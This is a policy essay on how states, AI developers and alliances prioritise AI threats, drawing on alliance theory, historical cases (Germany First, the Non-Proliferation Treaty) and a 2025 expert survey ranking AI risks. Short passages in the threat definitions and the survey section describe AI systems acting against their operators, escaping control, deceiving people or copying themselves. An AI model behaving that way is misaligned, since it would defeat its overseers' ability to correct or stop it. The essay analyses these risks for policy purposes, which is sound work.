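# How governments, developers and alliances choose which AI threat to put first

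## The threats, the choosers and the criteria

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm in several ways. A hostile state might use it to gain a military or economic advantage. Criminals or terrorists might use it to build weapons or break into computer networks. An AI system might act against the wishes of the people who run it, or the owners of the strongest systems might gain power that nobody else can check. Governments, companies and alliances have to act while researchers still disagree about which of these dangers is the most likely and which would be the worst. The main concern of each is the threat it puts first when it spends money, makes rules and conducts diplomacy.

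Suppose a dozen allied countries set up a common fund for AI security. They could spend it on intelligence about a rival's data centres, on protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers, on testing whether new AI models obey their operators, or on competition lawyers to stop one company from taking over a market. They would presumably spend some on each. Diplomacy and law are harder to divide than money. If the coalition refuses to sell advanced chips to the rival, it will find it harder to persuade that rival to accept joint limits on dangerous systems, and if it accepts such limits itself, it may lose part of its lead. The coalition's institutions would also have limited capacity to handle several threats at once. *The Algorithm and the Alliance*, from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, points out that security institutions grew up when serious threats came rarely enough for officials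 to deal with them one at a time.

Companies and other bodies, as well as states, choose which threats to put first. They can belong to a coalition, whose members act together against a threat whether or not a treaty binds them. Nuclear weapons and the internet began inside government, but private firms have led the development of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, treats this difference as a complication for lawmakers. In the United States, companies currently seem to have the strongest motive and the greatest ability to build powerful AI, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). But they are not fully separate from the state. The Pentagon's AI office has made awards with a ceiling of US$200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four of the "frontier developers", the companies that build the most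 capable models of their time.

### Five candidates for the main concern

The rival-state threat is the danger that another country gains power or does harm through AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) derives this threat from the structure of international politics. No central authority protects states from one another, so each relies on its own strength, and a state that quickly gains power alarms the others even if it only wants to be safe. AI raises the stakes because it could strengthen a state's economy by automating labour and let its army dominate opponents.

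Misuse is deliberate harm that people do with AI. For example, AI tools can speed up a cyberattack, from scouting a network to writing the code that breaks into it, and so reduce the time, money and skill an attacker needs. State hackers can misuse AI too, but the term usually refers to criminals and terrorists, whom rival governments might have a common interest in stopping. Members of an American and Chinese dialogue that has met since 2019 explore that possibility in the Brookings Institution's *AI risks from non-state actors*.

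Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. Some analysts expect it to come suddenly, from systems that improve themselves until they far exceed human ability. The Federation of American Scientists also describes a slower route, in which institutions build AI so deeply into their decisions that the people nominally in charge have little real control, especially when time is short.

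Concentration of power is the danger that a company, a government or a small group gains lasting dominance through its control of AI. Unlike loss of control, it requires that someone can control the AI, so a perfectly obedient system would remove the danger of loss of control but make concentration of power possible. The remaining candidate is everyday harms, such as fraud and job loss. These come from many users and firms at once, and no single case threatens a country, but they compete with the catastrophic threats for the same officials and legislative time.

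In a Canadian exercise, the main threat and the recommended response depended on how AI developed. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa in March 2025 at the invitation of the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. The participants considered several futures for 2030, which differed in how capable AI had become, how well people could control it and how many actors had the most advanced systems. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) summarises the results. If progress stalls, misuse is the chief worry, and governments should promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences. If two or more actors each control a superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability), the chief worry is war between them, and if only one actor does,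 it is global tyranny. If nobody can control such a system, governments should have cooperated to prevent anyone from building it.

Some of this advice conflicts. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that a country that adopts too little AI could decline, and that adopting too much could displace human decision-makers. They urge governments to prepare for the whole range of futures but do not rank the dangers, so a finance ministry with a fixed budget would have to rank them itself.

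### What happens and who causes it

The five candidates differ in kind. A rival state is an actor, while loss of control and concentration of power are outcomes that could each follow from the acts of a rival, one's own government or a company. A rushed project in a rival country might produce a system that escapes its makers, and an analyst could file that event under both "rival state" and "loss of control". This overlap affects how to interpret expert rankings of AI risks.

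National security analysts often handle the difficulty by treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and the Federation of American Scientists applies this scheme to AI. Threat covers who acts and why, vulnerability covers where systems can fail or be exploited, and consequence covers the scale and duration of the harm. If an attack takes down a power grid, the attacker could be a foreign military unit, a criminal gang or an AI system that no one instructed to attack, but the consequence for a hospital on emergency generators is the same. Backup power and better-defended control systems help in all three cases, while a threat of retaliation helps only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker can be deterred. A coalition that is unsure of its enemy therefore has some reason to spend on reducing vulnerability and consequence, although hardening systems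 will not prevent a dictatorship or restore a balance of power.

The source of a threat can also change during a crisis. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which an authoritarian state flies spy drones over a robotics company. The company destroys the drones and then attacks drone bases in the foreign country without permission. When its own government sends the police, the executives respond with a covert cyberattack on the government, which traces the attack and sends its armed forces against the company. Robotics companies elsewhere become alarmed, and armed conflicts break out between companies and governments in many countries. The scenario is not evidence of how likely such events are, but it illustrates how a strategy built around one named enemy could be out of date within days.

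### Walt's criteria and where they stop fitting

The study of alliances offers the best-developed account of how states decide whom to fear. An older theory, balance of power, predicts that states ally against the strongest state. A competing view, the bandwagoning hypothesis, predicts that they join the strongest. Walt (1988), in *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*, argues that both neglect too much by looking at capabilities alone. On his balance-of-threat theory, states ally against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful, and four things determine the level of threat:

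- aggregate power, meaning the total resources a state commands, such as population, industry and armed forces;
- geographic proximity;
- offensive capability, meaning the means to attack others;
- perceived intentions, meaning how aggressive the state appears to those who watch it.

The world wars fit the older theory poorly. In the Second World War the United States, Britain and Russia together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1, so the coalition formed against the weaker side. Walt argues that Germany's conduct made it more dangerous than its stronger opponents. His main evidence comes from Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. In 1946 Iran's leaders repeatedly asked the American ambassador what concrete help they could expect against Soviet pressure, and received cautious answers. In October the Shah nevertheless ordered his prime minister to expel the communist Tudeh party from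 the cabinet, and Washington announced a sale of military equipment only afterwards. Some historians give more of the credit to the ambassador's private encouragement. Walt concedes that a balance of threats would be hard to measure. The fourth criterion also risks circularity, because an analyst who knows which alliance formed can usually find evidence of the fear behind it.

Three of the criteria still apply fairly well to states that compete over technology. Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira (2024), in *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*, use the theory to examine Western responses to China between 2017 and 2023, including export controls and bans on Chinese companies. They find China's aggregate power, offensive capabilities and aggressive intentions relevant, but write of the "vanishing importance of the geographic dimension". Aggregate power may also matter less in cyberspace. *The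 Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that a small and less advanced country can threaten a more advanced one, which has many more digital targets.

Walt's four criteria fit AI systems badly. An AI system has no population or territory, and its aggregate power consists of the computers, money and permissions that people give it or that it takes. Proximity has no clear meaning for software that may already run inside the defender's own network. Offensive capability is the easiest to apply, because testers can check whether a model can break into a system, although the Federation of American Scientists warns that existing tests often fail to capture performance under hostile or fast-changing conditions. Perceived intentions are the hardest to apply. Diplomats judge a state by its declared policy and past conduct, but developers have to predict what an AI system will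 do outside a test from its behaviour inside it, and the same model may behave differently under other instructions. The chapter on risk in the Federation's *Converging Risks* (2026) discusses AI as a source of threat in terms of capability, intent and control. Walt's criteria don't include control, presumably because a defender never controls a foreign state.

A company fits Walt's theory poorly in a different way. It has revenue, staff and computing power, and its models may have offensive uses, but it has no army and is subject to the law of a state. No one is closer to it than its home government, which may also be its customer, as the Pentagon's awards show, and may regard it as its best asset against a foreign rival. In Walt's theory, states respond to a threat by finding allies. A government that fears a company within its borders can regulate it, break it up, buy from a competitor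 or take it over, and the theory does not indicate which it will choose.

### What allies fear from each other

Even allies that agree on the enemy face two opposing fears, which Snyder (1984) describes in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* using terms he credits to Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment is the fear that a partner will not be there when needed, and entrapment is the fear that a partner will drag the state into a conflict it does not want. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, explains why the two are so hard to manage together. A state that keeps its distance to avoid entrapment makes its partner doubt it and perhaps look for a better ally, while a state that promises unconditional support to avoid abandonment emboldens its partner to take risks.

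Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, understood that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. By Snyder's account he could do little about it, because he feared that France and Russia would desert Britain if he tried to reassure Berlin. Snyder finds that the fear of losing allies limits a state's policy towards its adversary more when there are several great powers than when there are only two, because with two the smaller allies have nowhere else to go.

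Both fears apply to AI. A small country whose strongest ally is racing for technical supremacy may worry that decisions it had no part in will lead to a confrontation or an accident. If it objects too loudly, it may lose access to the ally's best models or its intelligence on attacks. The stronger ally may worry that its partners will make a separate deal with the rival. In either case, a government can end up endorsing a main concern it would not have chosen alone.

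### How a danger becomes a security matter

How officials describe a danger also affects its priority. In securitisation, a political actor presents an issue as an existential threat to something an audience values, and so justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy or suspending normal procedure. An issue counts as securitised if the audience accepts this presentation, whether or not the danger is real.

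Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this process in 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They coded passages by theme and counted how often themes appeared together. They found two vocabularies in the government texts. One is based on threats and is used to identify an adversary, stress urgency and support extraordinary action. The other is based on risks, has no definite enemy, and leads to monitoring and familiar kinds of regulation. Across the whole collection, passages about an adversary overlapped with militarisation 18 times and with regulation once, while passages about risk overlapped with regulation 66 times and with militarisation 27 times. A government text's vocabulary seemed to depend on the department or agency that issued it.

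The technical and scientific organisations tended instead to present AI as a danger to humanity as a whole that calls for coordination across borders, an approach Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call macrosecuritisation. Their sample is small and they selected it themselves, so the counts are a guide to how these institutions talk but cannot establish that the talk altered a budget. The counts do suggest a bias towards threats from rival states, because threat language needs an identifiable enemy. Loss of control may be just as grave but has no such enemy, and fraud and job loss sound like matters for ordinary regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk because they think it favours cooperation and lasts longer. Someone who thinks catastrophe is close could reply that ordinary procedure is too slow to deal with it.

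### One choice in numbers

A small calculation combines these influences. Suppose a government considers only two dangers, a rival state and loss of control. The rival is the worse danger with probability *p*, and otherwise loss of control is worse. The government can race, which means speeding up AI development with less caution to stay ahead of the rival, or it can slow down. The table gives the loss from each combination of danger and choice, in arbitrary units of harm. **All the numbers are invented.**

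| Policy | Worst danger is the rival | Worst danger is loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | 80 |
| Slow down | 50 | 20 |

The usual method is to compare expected losses. One multiplies each loss by its probability and adds the results:

Racing: 10*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 70*p*

Slowing down: 50*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 30*p*

The expected losses are equal at *p* = 0.6, and racing is better only above that value. A government that puts *p* at 0.7 expects to lose 31 by racing and 41 by slowing down, so it races. The threshold depends on the losses assumed. If racing into a loss of control meant a loss of 200 instead of 80, racing would be better only above about 0.82, and the same government would slow down even though its estimate of *p* had not changed.

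Some decision-makers distrust these probabilities because no one has a record of past cases from which to calculate them. They can use minimax regret instead. Regret is the loss suffered minus the smallest loss that was possible, given how things turned out. A government that slows down and finds that the rival was the worst danger loses 50 when it could have lost 10, a regret of 40. A government that races and finds that the danger was loss of control loses 80 when it could have lost 20, a regret of 60. The rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is slowing down (40 against 60). So at *p* = 0.7 the two methods give opposite advice.

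Neither is clearly the right one. Minimax regret does not depend on *p*, so an official following it would slow down even at *p* = 0.95, where the expected loss is 48.5 from slowing down and only 13.5 from racing. Expected loss is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*, and an official who wants to race can justify it by moving a guess from 0.55 to 0.65. The Federation of American Scientists recommends policies that perform well across a range of possible futures, which is similar in aim to minimax regret, though it gives no formula.

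The government might also try to find out more before it chooses. The value of that information is how much it reduces the government's expected loss. With perfect information, the government would race when the rival was the worst danger and lose 10, and slow down otherwise and lose 20. At *p* = 0.7, its expected loss would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13, compared with 31 without the information, so the information is worth 18. The value is highest at the threshold of 0.6, where it reaches 24, and falls as the government becomes more certain in either direction. Real intelligence is imperfect, and a source that was right 80% of the time, whichever danger was the worst, would be worth 8.8 at *p* = 0.7, less than half as much as perfect information.

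Information has this value only if it could change the decision and comes in time. A finding that moves *p* from 0.95 to 0.7, for example, does not change the expected-loss choice. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask, among other things, what evidence would change their minds about a risk and whether they expect it before the chance to act has passed. The calculation also assumes that *p* and the losses stay fixed whatever the government does. That assumption fails if, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues, racing itself raises the danger of conflict.

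An ally might accept every loss in the table but put *p* at 0.5. It would then expect to lose 45 if the coalition races and 35 if it slows down, so it would prefer to slow down. Each partner expects to do better by 10, on its own estimate, if its own policy prevails. A partner that expected to lose more than 10 from a rupture would therefore do better to give way, so fear of abandonment can affect the choice. The partners could instead look for an answer that settles the disagreement. A perfect answer would be worth 18 to the first government and 20 to the ally, more than either would gain by winning the argument. If they can't get an answer in time, the coalition's choice will depend on whose probability it adopts, which rule it applies and how much loss each partner would accept to avoid a rupture. Any one of these can reverse the policy even if the dangers stay the same.

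## Two earlier alliances that had to choose

Nobody can yet compare a government's ranking of AI threats with what happened, because most of the feared events have not occurred. Historians can make that comparison for older choices. In 1940 and 1941 American and British officers agreed that their countries should defeat Germany before Japan. In the 1960s the United States came to treat the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger in its own right, and worked against it with the Soviet Union, its main rival. Historians can learn a good deal from the archives about what officials knew and what their allies wanted, but not what would have happened under a different choice, so a good outcome does not prove that the choice was right.

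### Germany first

For most of the two decades before the Second World War, American officers expected to fight Japan. *Germany First*, a study by the US Army historian Morton, traces how they changed their minds. Their main war plan assumed a war in the Pacific between the United States and Japan alone. They also studied a war against Britain and Japan together, though they knew it was very unlikely. In that war, they would seek a decisive victory in the Atlantic, where the stronger enemy would be, and stay on the defensive in the Pacific. The exercise made them think through a war in two oceans, and in 1939 they made much the same argument about Germany.

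The fall of France in June 1940 made the problem urgent. The planners calculated that if Germany and Italy captured the British and French fleets, they could begin operations in the Western Hemisphere within six months, and the United States needed the same six months to mobilise, equip and train its forces. General George Marshall, the army chief, thought it was time to stop sending Britain munitions that American troops would need, and the planners wanted to assume that Britain would be knocked out of the war. President Franklin Roosevelt assumed that Britain would fight on, and kept some aid flowing. Neither he nor the planners had much evidence. In August the army and navy sent observers to London, and the two generals among them came home impressed by British organisation and confidence. Their reports strengthened the case for more aid, although their British hosts stood to gain from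 that conclusion.

Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, set out the choice that November in the Navy Department's *Plan Dog Memo* (1940). Under option A, the United States would concentrate on defending the Americas. Under B, it would launch a full offensive against Japan, and under C, it would send the strongest possible help to its friends in both Europe and Asia. Under D, it would prepare a strong offensive in the Atlantic as Britain's ally and remain on the defensive in the Pacific. Stark preferred D, and the memo is named after the word for that letter in the military spelling alphabet, "Dog".

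Stark ranked the enemies mainly by what would follow if each one won. He wrote that if Britain won decisively against Germany, the United States could win everywhere, but that if Britain lost, the United States might not win anywhere. He thought Britain could easily lose without active American help and that the British were too optimistic about their chances. A victorious Germany might then make Latin America dependent on its trade and install friendly regimes there. Stark saw no comparable danger from Japan. He doubted that the United States should reduce Japan to an inferior power, because he wanted a balance of power in Asia.

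He also asked which mistakes the country could reverse. A full war against Japan would take several years and absorb the whole American effort. If Britain fell in the meantime, the fleet would have to return to the Atlantic and give up whatever it had gained. A limited war was hardly safer, since a defeat might lead the public to demand reinforcements and turn it into an unlimited one. Under option D, by contrast, the United States might acquire bases in Africa that would help to defend South America even if Britain collapsed. This reasoning resembles minimax regret, although Stark did no calculation. He acknowledged that his choice might mean losing the Philippines and most American influence in the Far East.

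Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, told his staff to strengthen Stark's policy and to avoid arguments inconsistent with it. But he also wanted American ships at Singapore, the base Britain relied on to defend its possessions in Asia. Roosevelt turned down one such request in October 1940, a month before an election. British officers raised Singapore again when the two staffs met in Washington from January to March 1941, and the American delegates refused, out of the fear of entrapment that Snyder describes. They thought that underwriting its defence would be "a strategic error of incalculable magnitude", and they had instructions not to entrust their country's future to British direction.

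Morton concludes that the Americans put Germany first entirely because they judged it to be in their own interest. The quarrel over Singapore supports him, and so does the timing, since Marshall had raised in June 1940 the idea of a main effort in the Atlantic. But "entirely" seems too strong, because the American judgement depended on whether Britain could survive, and much of the evidence on that came from London.

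The delegates' report, *United States-British Staff Conversations* (Embick, Bellairs and colleagues, 1941), usually called ABC-1, put Germany first because it was the predominant member of the enemy alliance, which made the Atlantic and Europe the decisive theatre. If Japan entered the war, strategy in the Far East would be defensive. Both governments still had to confirm the agreement, and Roosevelt withheld his approval, but his officers went on planning as though he had given it. In January he had estimated a one-in-five chance that Germany and Japan would act against the United States at the same time, but by mid-December the country was at war with both.

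Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later. The American public was angry mainly at Japan, but Germany remained the first priority. The Joint Board's *Tentative U.S. Views on Subjects of British Memorandum, Dec. 18*, a paper by the senior American army and navy planning body, calls for an eventual all-out offensive first against Germany and then against Japan. Roosevelt's and Churchill's military staffs confirmed this order at a conference in Washington that winter. The attack did not change the priority because the planners had designed it for a war with two enemies and had already accepted heavy losses in the Pacific.

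The actual deployments looked rather different. These are approximate totals for the American armed services after two years of war.

| End of 1943 | Against Japan | Against Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 1.9 million | 1.8 million |
| Aircraft | 7,900 | 8,800 |
| Warships | 713 | 515 |

Japan's rapid advance had forced the United States to urgently garrison Australia and the islands on the route to it, and each new position needed supplies and protection. In July 1942, when the British refused to invade France that year, Marshall and the new head of the navy, Admiral Ernest King, proposed turning to the Pacific instead. Roosevelt overruled them. The warship figures exaggerate the departure from the plan, since the British navy covered much of the Atlantic. The American army eventually followed the stated priority, and when Germany surrendered in May 1945, 68 of the army's 89 divisions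 were in Europe and the Mediterranean. "Germany first" therefore decided where the largest offensive would take place, but it was a very poor guide to how resources were divided in 1943.

### A treaty with the main rival

On 16 October 1964 China exploded its first nuclear device and became the fifth country with the bomb. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers had considered bombing the Chinese nuclear plants beforehand. In September they decided against an unprovoked American attack but agreed to explore joint action with the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China. The Soviet ambassador showed no interest.

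Countries other than China might also build nuclear weapons. India might want a bomb because China had one, and Pakistan might then want one because of India. Japan, West Germany, Sweden and Israel also had the skills to build them. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Washington had opposed the spread of the bomb for years, but it had usually chosen to keep its allies content when the two aims conflicted.

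President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, to review American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. Its options ranged from tolerating some new nuclear states to a worldwide campaign against any more of them. The main argument for tolerance was that if China was the main threat in Asia, an Indian or Japanese bomb might help to contain it, a possibility that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had raised himself. The committee unanimously rejected this argument in its report of January 1965, on the grounds that new nuclear forces, even in the hands of friends, would endanger the United States by making crises harder to control and encouraging neighbours to follow. It recommended a much greater effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, including a treaty against it and a ban on all nuclear tests.

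The treaty conflicted with a plan for the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). American officials had proposed a multilateral force, a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews from several member countries. They hoped that a share in this fleet would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb. The Soviet Union, which had lost more than 20 million people in the war with Germany, saw the fleet as a step towards a German bomb and refused to sign a treaty that allowed such a fleet. The United States was therefore unlikely to be able to both reassure West Germany with the fleet and get the Soviet Union to sign.

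Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to accept the fleet in December 1964, partly because Britain disliked the plan and Congress had little enthusiasm for it. Gilpatric reported a month later, so his report can't have caused that decision. Johnson kept the report secret, and historians disagree about how far it changed policy. The fleet remained a possibility until 1966, when NATO settled on a Nuclear Planning Group, in which West Germany could discuss nuclear strategy without owning any part of a weapon. In the same months, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the central clauses of a treaty that would bar nuclear states from transferring weapons, or control over them, to anyone. American warheads could stay in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them.

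The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Its two sponsors, the United States and the Soviet Union, had remained rivals throughout the negotiations. The Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American forces and rapidly building more intercontinental missiles, and seven weeks after the signing its troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The American Senate delayed its approval until March 1969, but the treaty survived. It required little trust from either superpower, since neither had to give up any weapons and each had its own reasons for keeping the bomb from its friends as well as its enemies.

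The allies and the non-aligned countries made most of the sacrifices. West German politicians complained that Washington had negotiated without consulting them. They feared that international inspectors would spy on their civil nuclear industry and that the treaty would rule out a future European nuclear force. Some had hoped to trade a promise not to build the bomb for progress on German reunification, but got nothing. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Italy shared several of these objections. India refused to join a treaty that let five countries keep their weapons and gave it no firm guarantee against China.

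Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty probably helped, but American security guarantees and the cost of a nuclear programme also discouraged some governments. The United States kept arming against the Soviet Union, and the new priority shaped its diplomacy much more than its military budget.

### When states balance, wait or hedge

Walt's criteria help explain whom a state fears. Savic and Shirkey's *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* examines how the state then responds, and how uncertainty affects that response. A state may balance, which in their usage means building up arms or alliances against a threat that nobody has yet carried out. It may bandwagon by siding with the challenger, or hide by deliberately doing nothing. It may also hedge by mixing these policies, as Poland did in the 1930s, when it could neither escape Germany's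 notice nor count on effective help.

In their account, states balance only when they face a commitment problem. A rising state may promise to use its new power harmlessly, but it cannot bind itself to that promise, and even a sincere government may change its mind or lose office. If the promise were reliable, both sides could bargain and save the cost of arming.

Savic and Shirkey also argue that doubt about a challenger's capabilities obstructs balancing more than doubt about its intentions. In their model, the smallest coalition that can offset the threat has *n* members, where

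*n* = *α*(*β* + *γ*)*N* / *x*

*N* is the number of states that could join, and *x* is the size of the response each can make. *β* is the challenger's share of total power, *γ* is what it gains from its latest move, and *α* is how aggressive it is, from 0 to 1. In an invented example with *N* = 10, *x* = 0.6, *β* = 0.25 and *γ* = 0.05, an aggressive challenger (*α* = 1) calls for a coalition of five, and a harmless one (*α* = 0) calls for none. States that know these figures but not the challenger's aims can assemble five members and wait. If *β* might be as high as 0.37, they may need seven, which gives each state more reason to doubt that the coalition will succeed and to leave the effort to others.

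The model fixes *α* at the start, so it leaves out the possibility that forming a coalition makes the challenger more hostile. This weakness matters for any arms race. If the challenger sees the coalition as a threat, assembling five members and waiting may be less prudent than it appears.

Their third claim is that states may postpone balancing because they are still rearming or hope time will show that the danger was exaggerated. Savic and Shirkey find this temptation stronger than the temptation to leave the work to another state. In their study of the 1930s, Britain and France largely understood Hitler's aims but expected to be better armed by 1940. British and French intelligence services counted German soldiers and aircraft fairly accurately but overrated their quality.

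The American decisions of 1940 fit much of this theory. Officials changed their view of aid to Britain after they learned more about its ability to hold out, while their view of Hitler's aims changed little. Delay fits as well, since Stark wanted to build up American forces and stay out of the fighting until the country decided to enter the war. But this delay is hard to distinguish from leaving the fighting to Britain, which was already at war with Germany. A larger limitation is that the theory explains whether a state resists a challenger, while Stark had to rank two of them. Once Japan had attacked, the American response was no longer balancing by Savic and Shirkey's definition, so the theory explains little about why the priority stayed the same after Pearl Harbor.

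The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives mixed support. The Gilpatric Committee's worry about friendly nuclear states involved a commitment problem, since a friendly state may have a different government in ten years. The Soviet Union objected to the weapons West Germany might get access to through the fleet, whatever Bonn promised, which fits the emphasis on capabilities. Savic and Shirkey similarly argue that President Ronald Reagan never trusted Soviet intentions and signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles because each side could monitor the other's reductions. Hedging describes some of the reluctant states well. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 but did not ratify it until 1975, and Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. But the superpowers' conduct hardly counts as balancing, because they restrained their friends by treaty instead of gathering forces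 against a challenger. The danger they had in mind was a growing number of nuclear states, many of them friendly.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both cases involved identifiable states. Germany had a fleet and factories that others could count, and a government that could surrender. Every potential nuclear power had a government that could sign a treaty and admit inspectors to its reactors. These conditions still hold when the main concern is another country's AI programme. The 1968 treaty is also some encouragement to those who want the United States and China to cooperate against criminals or uncontrolled systems while still competing.

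They don't hold for the other AI threats. Savic and Shirkey's definition of balancing excludes efforts against non-state actors, and their formula requires an estimate of the challenger's strength, but a criminal group may be unknown until it strikes. An AI system that acts against its operators has no government to deter or bargain with, and its developer can't treat its assurances as a commitment. The nuclear states that signed the treaty in 1968 owned their weapons and could promise not to hand them over, which is harder for governments to do when private companies own the AI systems. China announced its nuclear test the day it took place, but after an AI incident a coalition may have to respond before it has identified the attacker.

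## Surveys that asked experts to rank AI risks

Governments can ask experts to rank AI threats before most of them have occurred. In 2025 and 2026, researchers surveyed AI specialists from 37 countries, American national security practitioners and a group that assessed threats to Australia. None of the respondents had to divide a budget or satisfy an ally, but their answers still differed, partly because the researchers had asked different questions.

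### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these surveys in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025.

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times without meeting. Each expert gives a rating and may add reasons. The researchers then show everyone the spread of ratings and the anonymous comments, and each expert can revise their answer. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the rest, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements that arose only because people understood a definition differently. The method can also produce less useful agreement if members drift towards the middle of the ratings they have just seen. In this study, the researchers filled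 in each expert's previous answers in advance, which saved time but made it easy to leave those answers unchanged. About four in five of the experts completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks came from a catalogue that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had compiled from 74 earlier frameworks. For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this for two scenarios. The first, business as usual, assumed that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks. The second assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", which the experts had to imagine for themselves.

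These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. In the study, "competitive dynamics" means racing by developers or states, which may lead them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread unintentionally.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
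| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tie on mean severity, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities were more likely to end in catastrophe. For example, suppose an expert divides the points for one risk equally between levels 3 and 4, and for another equally among levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both risks have a mean of 3.5, but the chance of catastrophe (level 5) is zero for the first and 25% for the second.

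Which measure is better depends on what an official wants to prevent. For an official who wants to minimise expected loss, the chance of catastrophe would be the better measure, because the levels of harm rise so steeply. Severe financial harm ends at $10 billion, and catastrophic harm starts at $100 billion. Ranked by that chance, false information would drop out of the top five. The study's closest equivalent to loss of control is AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. This risk missed the severity list, but its chance of catastrophe under business as usual was about 17%, well above the figure for false information.

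The order within the five deserves little weight. The first and last differ by only 0.05 points of severity. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap. Partly different people also rated these two risks, since 120 of the experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics.

With mitigation, the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Environmental harm and inequality replaced competitive dynamics and false information, which were among the five most severe risks. The two lists differ partly because this one is based on the chance of catastrophe and the other on mean severity. False information started at only 12.8%, so a fall of three points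 was enough to take it below 10%. Competitive dynamics started higher but fell by about ten points.

The experts seem to have expected less from mitigation for problems rooted in the wider economy. One called inequality "deeply entrenched", and another expected large models to keep consuming energy. But Saeri and colleagues point out that other risks may have fallen more because they are easier to reduce, because work on them is already under way, or because they started higher. The study cannot separate these explanations. The 10% line is only a reference point. Environmental harm ended at 12% and misaligned AI at 9%, a difference too small to justify moving a budget. Only 34 experts claimed any expertise in environmental harm, fewer than for any other risk.

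All the experts, whatever their field, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the panel chose them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each had 21.6%. Only dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation ranked in the top five on all three measures of severity, concern and danger left after mitigation, which makes them the study's most robust result.

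### Categories without an enemy

A coalition would struggle to choose a main concern from this result. "Dangerous capabilities" means that an AI system can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy itself. The study's definition covers harm from malicious people, a misaligned system or an unintended failure. An official could therefore cite the same 21.5% to support pursuing hackers, slowing development or testing models more thoroughly.

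The "weapons and cyberattacks" category requires a human user, who could be a state with an autonomous weapons programme or one person with an ordinary AI tool. It also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, since a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong to both. Competitive dynamics causes other harms, and the home country's developers contribute to it as much as the rival's do. None of the 24 categories corresponds to the rival-state threat, which is spread across weapons, disinformation and competitive dynamics. Power centralisation is the closest match to any of the five candidates for the main concern, although the study combines it with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

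These choices were reasonable for a study of harms. The panel already had to rate 24 risks in two scenarios, as well as the vulnerability of 14 economic sectors, and separating every risk by perpetrator would have made the questionnaire much longer. But without that separation, a government cannot use the ranking to decide whom to deter.

### How far to trust the percentages

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. The percentages may be too high, because even with mitigation, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups than for others. It is hard to see how either could kill a million people by 2030. Some experts may have been thinking of the intangible harms on the scale, such as a worldwide breakdown of trust.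 People with 100 points to spread over five boxes may also be reluctant to leave one empty.

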